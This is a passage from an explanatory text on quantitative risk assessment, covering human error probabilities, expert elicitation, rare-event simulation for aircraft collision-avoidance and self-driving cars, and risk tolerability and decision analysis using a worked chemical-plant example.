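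A THERP analyst breaks a task into steps, looks up a basic error probability for each in a handbook, and adjusts it for the conditions. In an example from Calley and Knudsen, operators have to restore signal power, restore control power and close at least one of two valves. They miss each of the first three steps with probability 0.006. Someone who has just forgotten one valve is likely to forget the other too, so the probability of missing the second valve after the first is 0.15 instead of 0.006. The task fails if the operators miss either power supply or both valves:

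0.006 + (0.994 × 0.006) + (0.994² × 0.006 × 0.15) ≈ 0.0129.

The figure of 0.15 comes from THERP's treatment of dependence, which has five levels. If *p* is the basic error probability, the probability of a second error after a first is *p* with no dependence, (1 + 19p)/20 with low, (1 + 6p)/7 with moderate, (1 + p)/2 with high, and 1 with complete dependence. For p = 0.006 these give 0.006, 0.06, 0.15, 0.5 and 1. The analyst's choice of level can therefore affect the result more than the handbook's value of *p* does.

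Analysts account for stress and workload by multiplying the basic error probabilities. Doubling them in the example, as THERP does for routine steps under a heavy workload, raises the total to about 0.026. SPAR-H, a simplified method that the NRC uses in its own plant models, starts from 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action, then multiplies by factors for time, stress, training and other conditions. A diagnosis with barely enough time gets a factor of ten, which gives 0.1, the same figure as for the operator in the chemical plant.

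The most favourable test of these methods used tasks with known error rates. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) reviews this experiment, in which Kirwan gave 30 such tasks to 30 experienced analysts, ten for each of three methods. On average, 72 percent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true rate. This is a generous standard, since an estimate anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1 would pass if the true rate were 0.01. The experiment also left out the diagnosis of accidents, which is the hardest part to predict.

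Analysts agreed less in an exercise that the European Commission's research centre at Ispra, Italy, ran with 15 teams. At first the teams divided the tasks so differently that the organisers could not compare their answers. The organisers then gave every team the same precisely defined error. The answers were then closer but still differed considerably, partly because teams using THERP used different tables, or different entries in the same table.

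In NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, 13 teams of analysts predicted, without knowing the results, how 14 real crews would handle emergencies in a full-scale control-room simulator in Norway. In one scenario, a pipe inside a steam generator ruptured and the crews lost the radiation readings that would normally reveal it. Half the crews did not find and isolate the ruptured generator in time. Many teams had underestimated the probability of failure for this task and for an even harder one. One team, using a simplified version of THERP, estimated a failure probability of 0.025 for a task that every crew failed. It had assumed that the crews would diagnose the problem correctly once they began to follow the written procedures.

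The same team was too pessimistic elsewhere. In a scenario where the reactor lost its normal cooling water, seven of ten crews started an emergency cooling procedure late, but all seven still started it in time to prevent core damage. The team had estimated a 31 percent chance that a crew that missed the first deadline would also miss the second. Most teams had followed THERP's assumption that one failure makes the next more likely, whereas the crews received new information as the accident developed. But seven successes are weak evidence, because all seven crews would still succeed about 7 percent of the time if the true probability of failure were 31 percent.

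No method consistently gave estimates that were too high or too low across the tasks, so a regulator cannot make an analysis cautious by choosing a supposedly cautious method. A later NRC study, run in the simulator of an American plant, had largely similar findings.

### Asking experts

When there are no usable records or tests, analysts ask people who know the system to estimate the probabilities. Confident or senior members can dominate a group discussion, so the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, keeps the experts apart. Each expert gives an anonymous estimate with reasons. A facilitator sends everyone a summary, the experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the estimates stop changing much. The group's answer is usually the median. The experts may end up agreeing because they have shared useful evidence, or only because those with outlying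 estimates have given in.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets experts discuss a question without requiring them to agree. Each expert first researches the question and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. The group then sees the anonymous answers and discusses differences in evidence and in how people understood the question. Finally, each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the facilitator averages these second estimates.

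The facilitator first has to convert the ranges to the same confidence level. If an expert is 50 percent confident in a range of 10 to 40, with a best guess of 20, the facilitator usually multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/50, which gives a 90 percent range of 2 to 56. Researchers have since used this kind of structured elicitation for risks such as AI-enabled cyber attacks.

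Averaging experts' estimates gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at TU Delft, proposed weighting experts by their performance on test questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows the answers but the experts do not. For each question, an expert estimates the 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile of the answer. Over many questions, about 5 percent of the true answers should fall below a well-calibrated expert's 5th percentile, 45 percent between the 5th percentile and the median, 45 percent between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5 percent above the 95th.

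Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. For the first, one true answer falls below the expert's range, four fall in each half and one falls above, which gives a score of about 0.83. The second is overconfident, with three true answers below the range, two in each half and three above, and scores about 0.002. To get an expert's weight, the analyst multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are. Narrow ranges seldom make up for poor calibration, because they affect the weight much less. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

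The evidence that performance weighting beats simple averaging is favourable but not conclusive. For a fair test, researchers check the weights on questions that weren't used to calculate them. Clemen (2008) found that performance weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke (2017) found that it did better in 26 of 33 later studies, which would be very unlikely if the methods were equally good. Much of the gain came from narrower ranges, since equal weighting tends to produce ranges that are well calibrated but wide. Both analyses depend on test questions with known answers. A volcanologist's record on past eruptions is relevant to the next one, but for a kind of accident that has never happened, nobody can check whether skill on the test questions carries over.

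### From uncertain inputs to a range

Each of these sources gives a range of possible values for an input. Analysts usually use Monte Carlo simulation to work out how these ranges affect the final result. They fit a distribution to each input, draw one value from each distribution, calculate the result and repeat this thousands of times. If they sort 10,000 results by size, the 500th and the 9,500th mark the ends of a 90 percent range.

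The main path to a runaway in the chemical plant multiplies three inputs: the frequency of cooling loss (0.1 a year), the probability that the operator fails (0.1) and the probability that the quench fails (0.02). An analyst might treat these as medians and be 90 percent confident that each is right to within a factor of three. If each input follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, the median result is 0.0002 runaways a year, or one in 5,000 years. The 90 percent range runs from about one in 33,000 years to one in 750 years. Setting all three inputs to their upper limits would give one in 185 years, which is much too pessimistic because the three are unlikely to be so high together.

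The average result is about one in 2,600 years, nearly twice as frequent as the median, because the high values raise it. A report that gives a single estimate should therefore specify whether it is the average or the median.

An error in the estimated failure probability of a type of pump applies to every pump of that type, as with the part used throughout a fleet of aircraft, so the program has to use the same draw for all of them. With the same factor-of-three uncertainty, sharing the draw makes the average probability that two identical pumps both fail 56 percent higher than separate draws would, even if the pumps fail independently.

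The range covers only the uncertainty the analyst put into the inputs. Analysts usually deal with doubts about the model itself by changing an assumption and rerunning the calculation. For example, if the quench needs both pumps, the runaway frequency is about once in 500 years, which is outside the 90 percent range.

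## What does simulation show that a tree cannot?

In the chemical plant's event tree, the operator fails to act with probability 0.1. The operator fails if the reaction becomes too hot to stop before they notice the alarm and shut the process down. The event tree contains only the probability of this outcome, while a simulation models the operator's response and the reaction over time, so an analyst can see how changes to the plant affect that probability.

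Suppose that the operator's response time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 8 minutes, which makes most responses quick and a few very slow. The time available is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 30 minutes, depending on how hot and how full the reactor was. If *a* minutes are available, the operator is too slow with probability e^(−a/8). Averaging this over the range gives

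P(operator fails) = (8/20) × (e^(−10/8) − e^(−30/8)) ≈ 0.105,

which is close to the figure in the tree. Now suppose that the equipment ages and loses heat less well, so that only 5 to 25 minutes are available. The same calculation gives 0.197. Runaways become almost twice as frequent, rising from about one in 4,400 years to one in 2,400. An analyst could easily leave the old figure of 0.1 in the tree, because the operator has not become any slower.

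A change in the plant can also weaken several safeguards at once. Suppose the quench fails 5 percent of the time when the reaction leaves less than 15 minutes and 1 percent of the time otherwise. In the original plant, its average failure probability is still 0.02. But the quench and the operator are both more likely to fail when the reaction is fast, so the probability that both fail is 51 percent higher than the product of their average failure probabilities.

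Analysts can put some of this into a tree by repeating branches. James, Harris and Hall, in *Comparison of Event Tree, Fault Tree and Markov Methods*, studied whether hydrogen released in an accident could explode and break the containment building of Sizewell B, a British reactor then under construction. Even their simplified tree had 15 branch points, because the same questions about hydrogen recurred in each of three periods of the accident. They also built a Markov model, in which the plant moves between a fixed set of states with a given probability in each short time step, and can return to a state it has left. The Markov model handled time more naturally but took seven months to develop, while the event tree took four weeks. The event tree, the Markov model and a fault tree all led to the same overall conclusions about the plant's weaknesses.

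Unexpectedly, they found that in one accident sequence the containment was almost ten times as likely to fail when its sprays and cooling fans were working as when both had failed. The sprays condense steam, and steam helps prevent hydrogen from exploding. The calculation left out every other way for the containment to fail, so it does not justify turning the sprays off. A tree can include this effect, as theirs did, but only if the analysts know about it and set the branch probabilities accordingly. A simulation of the steam and hydrogen could reveal the effect even if the analysts had not thought of it.

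### Kinds of simulation

Monte Carlo simulation is the simplest approach. Each run draws a response time and an available time for the operator, and with 10,000 runs the share of failures would typically be within about 0.003 of the exact answer. The other kinds of simulation differ mainly in what happens within a run, and analysts can repeat most of them with random inputs in the same way.

Discrete-event simulation suits problems with repairs, queues and spare parts. The program keeps a calendar of coming events, such as a breakdown or the end of a repair, and jumps from one to the next. Suppose each of the plant's two quench pumps runs for 1,000 hours on average before it breaks down, and takes 100 hours to repair. Each is out of service about 9 percent of the time, as in the fault tree. With a repair crew for each pump, both are out of service at once 0.8 percent of the time. With one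 crew for both, a broken pump sometimes has to wait, and the figure doubles to 1.6 percent, although each pump is out of service only slightly more often. A Markov model is enough for two pumps, but a simulation can also handle dozens of machines, night shifts and late deliveries.

A dynamic event tree keeps the branches but uses a physical model to determine when they occur. The program calculates the reactor's temperature from the moment the cooling stops. When the temperature reaches the alarm's setting, the program splits the run into two copies, one in which the alarm sounds and one in which it does not, and continues both. If the quench starts late in one copy, the reactor is already hotter, and the model calculates whether the quench can still prevent a runaway. This method suits accidents in which timing and physics affect each other, but the copies multiply quickly. Ten successive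 splits with three outcomes each would produce 59,049 copies, so programs usually drop the least likely ones, although some of these may matter, as with discarded cut sets.

System dynamics represents a system as quantities that build up or drain away, and is most useful for slow feedback. Suppose the plant's technicians can do 100 jobs a week and have 95 routine ones, and that every ten overdue jobs cause one extra breakdown a week. If 40 jobs are overdue, the technicians have 99 jobs a week and slowly catch up. If 60 are overdue, they have 101 and fall further behind every week. An event tree based on last year's average breakdown rate would not show this tipping point at 50 overdue jobs.

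Agent-based models simulate individuals, each with its own rules, and suit crowds, markets and traffic. A driver who brakes sharply makes the next driver brake, and this can cause a jam or collision that nobody programmed. The self-driving tests described below use an agent-based model.

### Why rare events need so many runs

If a failure has probability *p* and the analyst makes *n* independent runs, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of *p*, is

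√((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1 / √(expected number of failures).

A standard error of 10 percent therefore requires about 100 failures, which takes about 100/p runs. In the chemical plant, a loss of cooling leads to a runaway with probability 0.00218, so the analyst needs about 46,000 runs that start from a loss of cooling. If each run instead simulated a whole year of operation, the analyst would need about 460,000 runs, because most years have no loss of cooling. Estimating a failure probability of one in a million would take 100 million runs, or more than three years on a single processor at one second per run.

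Faster computers help, but the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes the same difficulty in self-driving cars, where nearly all the data come from uneventful driving. Statisticians have two main ways to deal with it.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the analyst makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. If *P(x)* is the real probability of a particular run *x* and *q(x)* is its probability in the altered simulation, each failure counts with a weight of

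W(x) = P(x) / q(x).

The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failures, divided by the total number of runs.

For example, once the chemical plant's alarm has sounded, the operator fails with probability 0.1 and the quench with probability 0.02, so both fail with probability 0.002. Plain sampling needs about 50,000 runs to estimate this with a standard error of 10 percent. If the analyst instead makes each fail half the time in the simulation, a quarter of the runs end in a runaway, and each of these gets a weight of (0.1/0.5) × (0.02/0.5) = 0.008. The estimate is still 0.25 × 0.008 = 0.002 on average, but 300 runs give the same standard error.

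The method works only if the altered simulation can still produce every run that leads to failure. Making an important kind of failure too rare is almost as bad as excluding it. Suppose a power cut can also cause a runaway, with probability 0.001, and the analyst, thinking it unimportant, simulates it with probability 0.00001. Each power cut would have a weight of 100, but 300 runs would almost certainly contain none. The analyst would report 0.002 instead of 0.003, with a small standard error, and nothing in the results would reveal the mistake.

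### Splitting

Splitting reaches a rare failure in stages, without changing the probabilities. The analyst needs a measure of how close a run is to failure, such as the reactor's temperature, and chooses some levels of that measure between the start of the run and failure.

1. The program starts 1,000 runs from the loss of cooling. Suppose that 218 reach the first temperature level. It saves the full state of the plant in each of these at the moment it gets there.
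2. It starts 1,000 new runs from the saved states, with new random numbers. Suppose that 100 reach the next level, and it saves those states too.
3. It starts another 1,000 runs from these, and 100 end in a runaway.

Multiplying the shares gives 0.218 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00218, with a standard error of about 15 percent at best. Plain sampling with 3,000 runs would produce six or seven runaways and a standard error of about 39 percent. The advantage of working in stages grows as the failure becomes rarer. For a probability of one in a million, six stages that each pass one run in ten would need about 32,000 runs in total, while plain sampling would need 100 million for the same accuracy.

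These figures assume that a run's chance of reaching the next level depends little on which saved state it started from. In practice, many later runs descend from a few early ones, which makes the real error larger. Splitting also depends on a good measure of closeness to failure. If a vessel can crack without warning at a normal temperature, adding temperature levels will not help find that failure.

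Subset simulation applies the same idea to models whose randomness is all in their inputs, such as the strength of a beam and the load on it. The program draws 1,000 sets of inputs and keeps the 100 that come closest to failure. It then makes small random changes to these, rejecting any change that leaves a set further from failure than all of the 100 were. It accepts the other changes in proportions that preserve the original distribution of the inputs. This produces 1,000 new sets, and the program again keeps the 100 closest to failure. Each round multiplies the estimated probability of failure by 0.1, until enough sets fail for the program to count them directly.

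### Searching for aircraft collisions

Engineers sometimes want to know how a system fails more than how often. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) looked for failures in prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. ACAS X was being developed to replace an older system, TCAS. Failure here meant a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

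In their method, a search program controls the random events in the simulation, such as how pilots fly when they have no instructions from ACAS X. It scores each simulated encounter by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities of its random events. It then adds a bonus if the aircraft nearly collide, or subtracts their closest distance if they do not. The most likely route to a near collision therefore scores highest. The program tries random events at first and gradually concentrates on choices that have scored well. It controls only the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator, so it could test ACAS X even though the researchers had only a compiled copy.

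The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. Plain Monte Carlo simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time. In several cases the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted, so the aircraft told to climb was now the lower one and climbed towards the other. In some encounters between three aircraft, each received conflicting messages from the other two, and the system told all three to follow the same climb rate. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

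The program chose unlucky events in encounters that were already dangerous, so the 18 percent is not a collision rate. To estimate a rate, engineers need ordinary or weighted sampling. In one set of 75 million simulated encounters, near collisions occurred in about one in 2,300 with TCAS and one in 2,800 with ACAS X. Lee and colleagues also searched 2,700 encounters for cases in which only one of the two systems failed. They found 28 near collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS, and 39 that happened with TCAS but not with ACAS X. The 28 are useful to designers because ACAS X could have new kinds of failure despite an overall improvement of 17 percent. But failures could still exist even if a search finds none.

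### Testing self-driving cars

According to *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), human drivers in the United States crash about 1.9 times per million miles. Measuring a rate that low with a standard error of 10 percent would take about 53 million miles of driving, and developers would have to start again after every substantial software change. Feng and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number of tests.

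The researchers first built simulated traffic from recordings of real drivers. They then altered it so that nearby cars drive normally most of the time, but at critical moments one of them is more likely than usual to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. Each crash is weighted by the product of the ratios of real to altered probability for every manoeuvre in the run. They trained a neural network to set the probabilities of the dangerous manoeuvres. Most moments in traffic carry no information about crashes, so they removed more than 99 percent of the time steps from the network's training data.

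On a simulated 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, the car crashed in about one run in 6 million in normal traffic and one in 310 in the altered traffic. The weighted crash rate in the altered traffic agreed with the normal rate, so the average crash there had a weight of about 1/20,000. The researchers wanted to estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent with 90 percent confidence. This required about 30 crashes, or 190 million runs, in normal traffic, but only about 91,000 runs in the altered traffic.

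Importance sampling can give wrong estimates. One version of the method underestimated the crash rate when the network gathered its own training data, because a network that never tries a dangerous manoeuvre cannot learn that the manoeuvre causes crashes. The remedy was to gather the data with a fixed policy that always left some chance of such manoeuvres.

They then put a real car running Autoware, a free driving program, on two test tracks in Michigan and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. Normal traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track. To save effort, they used simplified models of the other drivers, so the results are better evidence of the method's speed than of the car's safety on public roads.

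The same group has since tested a newer version of Autoware on a simulated urban route. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate from about 3,500 laps that this version crashes once every 330 miles. Human drivers in Michigan crash about once every 330,000 miles. The researchers acknowledge that Autoware may perform worse than systems like Waymo's, so the result does not apply to commercial robotaxis. The tests also exposed a fault that made the car get stuck in a roundabout when another vehicle entered at a particular position. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

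Simulated dangers can also improve a car's driving. University of Michigan Engineering (2026) reports that training with near misses as well as crashes improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90 percent in tests at the university's track.

### Does the simulator resemble the world?

Importance sampling and splitting reduce only the error that comes from having too few runs. Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the result of simulating normal traffic. If the simulated drivers are more careful than real ones, the estimated crash rate will still be wrong after a million more runs.

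Engineers validate a simulator by comparing it with reality, often starting with its parts. They can check simulated braking against recordings of real drivers, or simulated temperatures against a plant's logs. They can also compare overall results if the event is common enough to have a record. Liu and colleagues' simulation of human-driven traffic produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

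That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because it partly results from tuning. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in their companion paper on the method, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, that they repeatedly adjusted the rates of driver errors, such as failing to notice a nearby car, until the simulated crashes matched real statistics. A stronger test would be to predict crashes in another city without further adjustment. The driving tests also gave Autoware the exact positions of surrounding vehicles, so the estimated crash rate leaves out crashes that would happen because the car's cameras or other sensors missed something.

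A simulator's simplifications can bias the result in either direction. In the ACAS X simulations, sensors had no noise and pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, which makes collisions look less likely than they are. But the simulator also left out the early alerts pilots get about nearby traffic. Lee and colleagues therefore think real pilots would make some of the sudden manoeuvres in their results even less often than the model predicts.

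Rare events are the hardest to check. Suppose the plant's operator takes 8 minutes on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 8 minutes. An exponential distribution and a lognormal one both fit these figures, and both imply that about 2.3 percent of responses take longer than 30 minutes. But one response in 1,800 takes longer than an hour under the exponential, compared with one in 440 under the lognormal. The plant might need to record thousands of responses before the ones slower than 30 minutes showed which distribution is right. If an accident depends on a delay of an hour, the choice of distribution changes its probability by a factor of four.

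Regulators have begun to require validation. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers may use virtual tests as evidence of safety, but UN News (2026) reports that the test environments must meet strict credibility criteria. The regulation also requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report the results, so engineers will be able to compare real crashes and near misses with simulated ones.

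## How does a risk estimate lead to a decision?

An owner who estimates that the chemical plant will have a runaway about once in 4,600 years still has to decide whether that is safe enough and whether to pay for more safeguards. Regulators often compare such an estimate with a risk threshold, above which they judge an activity unacceptable. Decision analysis is a way to compare the available options with one another and choose the one with the best expected result. Many safety rules combine the two approaches.

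### Limits on the risk to one person

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sorts risks into three regions. According to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), a worker's risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year is unacceptable in all but exceptional cases, whatever the benefits. For members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. A risk between these levels is tolerable only if its owner has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

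The framework comes from the nuclear industry. HSE published a first version in 1988, after Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the public should be able to compare nuclear risks with other risks. The upper limit is also the basis for Britain's dose limit for radiation workers, 20 millisieverts a year. The University of Glasgow calculates that a worker who received this dose every year would face an average annual risk of death of 1 in 1,300.

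Suppose one worker at the chemical plant spends a fifth of the time close enough to the reactor for a runaway to be fatal. This worker's risk of being killed by a runaway is about 1 in 23,000 a year if the alarm and the quench have separate sensors, and about 1 in 7,600 if they share one. Both figures are in the middle region, so the limits do not determine which design the plant should have. This is common, because few British industries come near the upper limit. In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work.

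In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise how industry uses such figures. One easy mistake is to compare the risk from a single accident scenario with a limit on a person's total risk. Ten scenarios that each have a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of killing the same worker would all pass this test, although the worker's total risk would be 1 in 500 a year.

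### As low as reasonably practicable

Under the ALARP rule, the owner must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. To compare the two, HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million in 2001. This figure represents what many people would together pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of a particular person's life. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay £10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would together pay £1 million and prevent one death on average.

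If a runaway would kill ten people, separate sensors would prevent about 0.0044 deaths a year, a benefit worth £4,400 a year. An owner who had to pay £40,000 a year for them could argue that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An inspector might still insist on separate sensors as established good practice, which HSE relies on for most everyday hazards.

HSE combines these tests because each has a weakness when used alone. A fixed limit gives everyone the same minimum protection, but regulators who apply it to worst-case estimates may demand precautions that cost far more than they are worth. Weighing costs against benefits avoids this but sets no upper bound on the risk to any one person. A rule that every plant must use the best available technology takes no account of cost, and could require a furniture factory to be as clean as a medicines factory.

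The United States is debating how well fixed limits would work without a rule like ALARP. Its radiation regulations require doses to be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop this principle, keep the existing dose limits and require stricter precautions as workers' doses approach them. ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026) quotes a consultant who calls ALARA a "moving target" for regulation. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warns that parts of the proposal could allow higher doses in some cases, although still below the limit. The public limit is 100 millirem a year, equal to about ten chest X-rays, which leaves considerable room for higher doses. The NRC expects industry practice to keep doses far lower. The change was still pending in late August, according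 to *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026).

### Limits on large accidents

If each person's risk is the same, a limit on individual risk does not distinguish between a plant that could kill one neighbour and a plant that could kill a thousand. Regulators who also want to limit disasters use FN-curves, which plot the frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people against N. An FN-curve is Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve with deaths as the measure of damage.

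HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a political decision about a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament had discussed their risk, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. If every runaway at the chemical plant killed at least 50 people, even the design with separate sensors would slightly exceed the limit, at 1 in 4,600. If only one runaway in ten did so, both designs would be well within it.

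To extend this single point to larger accidents, the regulator has to choose a slope, which sets how quickly the allowed frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. The regulator could require a frequency ten times lower for ten times as many deaths, which would allow an accident with 500 deaths once in 50,000 years. A regulator who is more averse to disasters might require a frequency a hundred times lower, or once in 500,000 years. This choice can matter more than any error in the risk estimate. Around 1980, analysts at General Atomic, a reactor company, offered two alternative limit lines for reactor accidents. At a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, one line allowed 100 later deaths from cancer and the other allowed 0.1.

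### The US reactor safety goals

After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety urged it to adopt numerical goals. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes the result, a policy adopted in 1986 with two numerical objectives:

- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of death soon after a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents. *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* puts this at 5 in 10 million a year.
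- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes.

Both objectives protect individuals who live near a plant. Neither depends on how many people live there, so a reactor beside a city has to meet the same figures as one in the countryside.

Checking these objectives requires a level 3 study of the effects on health, which adds a great deal of uncertainty. The NRC therefore also uses a simpler benchmark of less than one core damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would average one such accident a century. The 1986 policy also suggested limiting the chance of a "large release" of radioactive material to one in a million per year. NRC staff spent years trying to define a large release, but found that any definition would make the limit far stricter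 than the health objectives, and gave up in 1993.

The NRC uses the goals mainly to judge whether its regulations are adequate, not to license individual plants. In 1990 it concluded that risk assessments were too uncertain for licensing. It compares the goals with the average of the estimated range instead of the median, which is more cautious.

### Choosing between options

In decision analysis, the analyst lists the options, works out the possible outcomes of each with their probabilities, and gives every outcome a value. A decision tree shows these in a diagram. It resembles an event tree, but some of its branches are choices and the rest are chance events. The analyst works backwards from the ends of the tree, averaging over the chance events and keeping the best option at each choice.

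Suppose the chemical plant has the shared sensor and a runaway would cost its owner $200 million. Separate sensors would cost $40,000 a year. Extra training would cost $18,000 a year and halve the operator's failure probability. The cost of lost batches is small enough to ignore.

| Option | Expected loss from runaways per year | Cost of measures per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | $131,300 | $0 | $131,300 |
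| Training only | $116,400 | $18,000 | $134,400 |
| Separate sensors only | $43,600 | $40,000 | $83,600 |
| Both | $23,800 | $58,000 | $81,800 |

Separate sensors save about $88,000 a year in expected losses, so they are well worth $40,000. They would be worth buying as long as the loss from a runaway exceeded about $91 million.

Training alone saves only about $15,000, because a well-trained operator still gets no warning when the shared sensor fails. With separate sensors, training saves nearly $20,000, which is more than it costs. An owner who assessed only the training would therefore reject part of the best plan. The owner can compare four combinations in a table, but a plan with hundreds of linked choices needs an optimisation method such as stochastic programming.

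### What it is worth to find out first

Suppose the plant's drawings are unclear, and the owner thinks the alarm and the quench are equally likely to share a sensor or to have separate ones already. Leaving the training aside, the owner can buy a second sensor now or pay for an inspection first.

Buying now saves $88,000 a year if the sensor is shared and nothing if it is not, for an average of $44,000. After paying $40,000, the owner gains $4,000 a year on average. An owner who knew the answer would buy only if the sensor was shared, and would gain $48,000 half of the time, or $24,000 on average. The value of information is the difference between the two results:

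0.5 × ($88,000 − $40,000) − (0.5 × $88,000 − $40,000) = $24,000 − $4,000 = $20,000 a year.

The gain comes from the half of cases in which the owner avoids spending $40,000 on a useless sensor. A single inspection brings this benefit every year the plant runs, so it could be worth much more than $20,000.

The value of this information depends on how uncertain the owner is. An owner who was already 90 percent sure that the sensor was shared would gain only $4,000 a year from learning the answer. The value also depends on how good the inspection is. If the inspector finds 90 percent of shared sensors and never reports one that does not exist, the inspection is worth $17,600 a year. If the inspector finds only 10 percent of them, it is worth nothing, because the owner would buy a second sensor whatever the inspector reported. Even if the inspector found no shared sensor, the owner would think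 it 47 percent likely that there was one, and buying a second sensor is worthwhile when that probability is above about 45 percent.

Information that could not change a decision has no value for that decision. For example, an owner who knows that the sensor is shared might commission a study of whether a runaway would cost $100 million or $500 million. Both figures are above the break-even point of $91 million, so the study could not change the decision about the sensor, although it might affect how much insurance to buy. The same reasoning applies to the value of testing an AI system before its release.

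### What expected loss leaves out

Expected loss gives one accident that kills 1,000 people the same weight as 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. The case for this is that dying is as bad for the victim in a small accident as in a large one, and that money spent on avoiding disasters could often save more people elsewhere. The case against is that a disaster does harm beyond the individual deaths. It can destroy a town or overwhelm its hospitals, and the NRC observed in its 1986 policy that a severe reactor accident could erode public confidence in nuclear power.

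In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee proposed a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2 to give extra weight to accidents with many early deaths. Used as an exponent, the coefficient makes one accident with 1,000 deaths count as much as about 4,000 separate deaths. A regulator who used this weighting could choose to prevent that accident instead of 3,000 separate deaths. Analysts can avoid this by giving every death the same weight and counting other harm, such as a ruined town, as an additional consequence.

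Decision analysis can also account for aversion to large financial losses by replacing money with utility, a measure of how much each outcome matters to the person deciding. Suppose the plant's owner has $210 million in total, cares equally about each halving of that wealth, and would have only $10 million left after a runaway. This owner should be willing to pay about $280,000 a year for the separate sensors, more than three times the expected saving.

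Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026) argue in *Beyond the Triplet* that the total harm can look acceptable even if it falls on the people with the least power or the fewest alternatives. They add that people care whether they consented to a risk, can control it and have a say in decisions about it. In their view, these are political questions that no calculation can settle. They also object that once people call a hazard a "risk", its opponents may have to prove that it is unacceptable, and the hazard can remain in place during years of analysis.

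A risk can be low on average but unfairly high for some people. In Britain in the late 1990s, the public's risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, below the level that HSE calls broadly acceptable. But some landlords were skipping simple safety checks, which put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity despite the low average.

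Analysts reply that refusing to calculate does not make a decision fairer. In *Generic Nuclear Safety Issues*, Heising (1980) quotes the bioethicist Margaret Maxey, who argues that comparing costs and risks lets a society prevent more deaths with limited public money, makes decisions less arbitrary, and gives the public a visible standard for judging officials. Heising adds that analysts can include public values in the calculation, but accepts that the results should guide regulators and not replace the legal process.

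This reply is a strong argument against making decisions without any numbers, but it does not address consent. An analyst can report the risk to tenants and landlords separately, but cannot calculate whether the landlords were entitled to impose risk on the tenants. HSE's limits already reflect a political judgement on a similar question, since they allow workers ten times as much risk as people who have it imposed on them. Troxell and colleagues want to keep probabilistic methods but also involve the affected people in deciding which harms to count.

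The two sides differ more over what happens to harms that are hard to measure. When the NRC evaluated its draft safety goals in 1985, a group of its senior staff recommended leaving out the noneconomic loss of things such as farmland, lakes and burial grounds because it was too difficult to quantify. The final policy set no goal for land contamination.

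## How does stochastic programming choose a plan?

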